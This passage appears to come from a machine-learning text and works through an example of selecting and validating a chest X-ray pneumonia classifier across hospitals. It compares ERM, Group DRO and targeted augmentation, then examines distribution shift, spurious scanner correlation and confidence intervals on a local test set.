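The team has to choose a method and, as a separate question, decide whether the resulting model is safe. To choose the method, it holds out each of the five hospitals in turn and compares ERM, Group DRO, and ERM with targeted augmentation, which varies the contrast and covers the image corners where technicians place their markers. It calculates the AUC within each hospital because a model can raise a pooled AUC by recognising the hospital.

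To choose settings for test hospital A, the team trains on three of the other four hospitals, validates on the fourth, and averages over the four possible splits. Repeating this for every test hospital, with ten settings for each of three methods, would take 600 training runs. But a model trained without A and B can be validated on B when A is the test hospital, and on A when B is. Each run is therefore used twice, and 300 are enough. The team then retrains each method on four hospitals with its best settings, using five random seeds for each test hospital, which adds 75 runs.

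| Held-out hospital | ERM | Group DRO | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| D | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| E | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.796 |

Augmentation beats ERM at every hospital, by 0.022 on average. If the five hospitals are a fair sample, the 95% interval for the average gain is about 0.006 to 0.038. The interval for the gain at a sixth hospital is much wider, from about −0.02 to +0.06, because the gain varies between hospitals. The team chooses augmentation, knowing that it may not help at this particular hospital. If it had looked only at hospital D, it would have expected a gain of 0.04 and thought Group DRO was nearly as good.

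The team also checks why the AUC is so low at hospital D. ERM scores 0.83 on held-out patients from its training hospitals and 0.71 at D. When the team replaces some of the training data with data from half of D's patients and tests on the other half, the AUC is 0.76. The shift therefore explains about 0.05 of the 0.12 gap, and most of the rest is probably because D's X-rays are harder to classify.

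In the team's data, patients on portable scanners have pneumonia more often, so the team builds the three resampled training sets described earlier. With no link between scanner and disease, ERM and augmentation both have a worst-group accuracy of 70%. With disease rates of 20% and 3.3%, ERM falls to 61% and augmentation to 66%. With every sick patient on a portable scanner, ERM falls to 45% and augmentation to 60%. Augmentation makes the model rely less on the scanner but does not remove the problem.

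Finally, the team tests the chosen model on the 600 local X-rays, using a decision threshold fixed beforehand. Sixty of the patients have pneumonia, and the model finds 48 of them, or 80%, with a 95% interval of about 68% to 88%. Of the 20 pneumonia patients X-rayed with portable scanners, it finds 12, or 60%, with an interval of about 39% to 78%. If the hospital requires the model to find at least 75% of cases, the test does not show that it meets this requirement, because the overall interval extends below 75%. The lower rate on portable scanners is also a reason for concern.

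To narrow the overall interval to about five points either way, the team would need about 250 sick patients, or about 2,500 labelled X-rays. Until it has them, it can run the model without showing the predictions to doctors. It could also add some of the new labels to the training set, as long as it tests on different patients. On Camelyon17, adding new labels helped more than IRM, CORAL or Group DRO.
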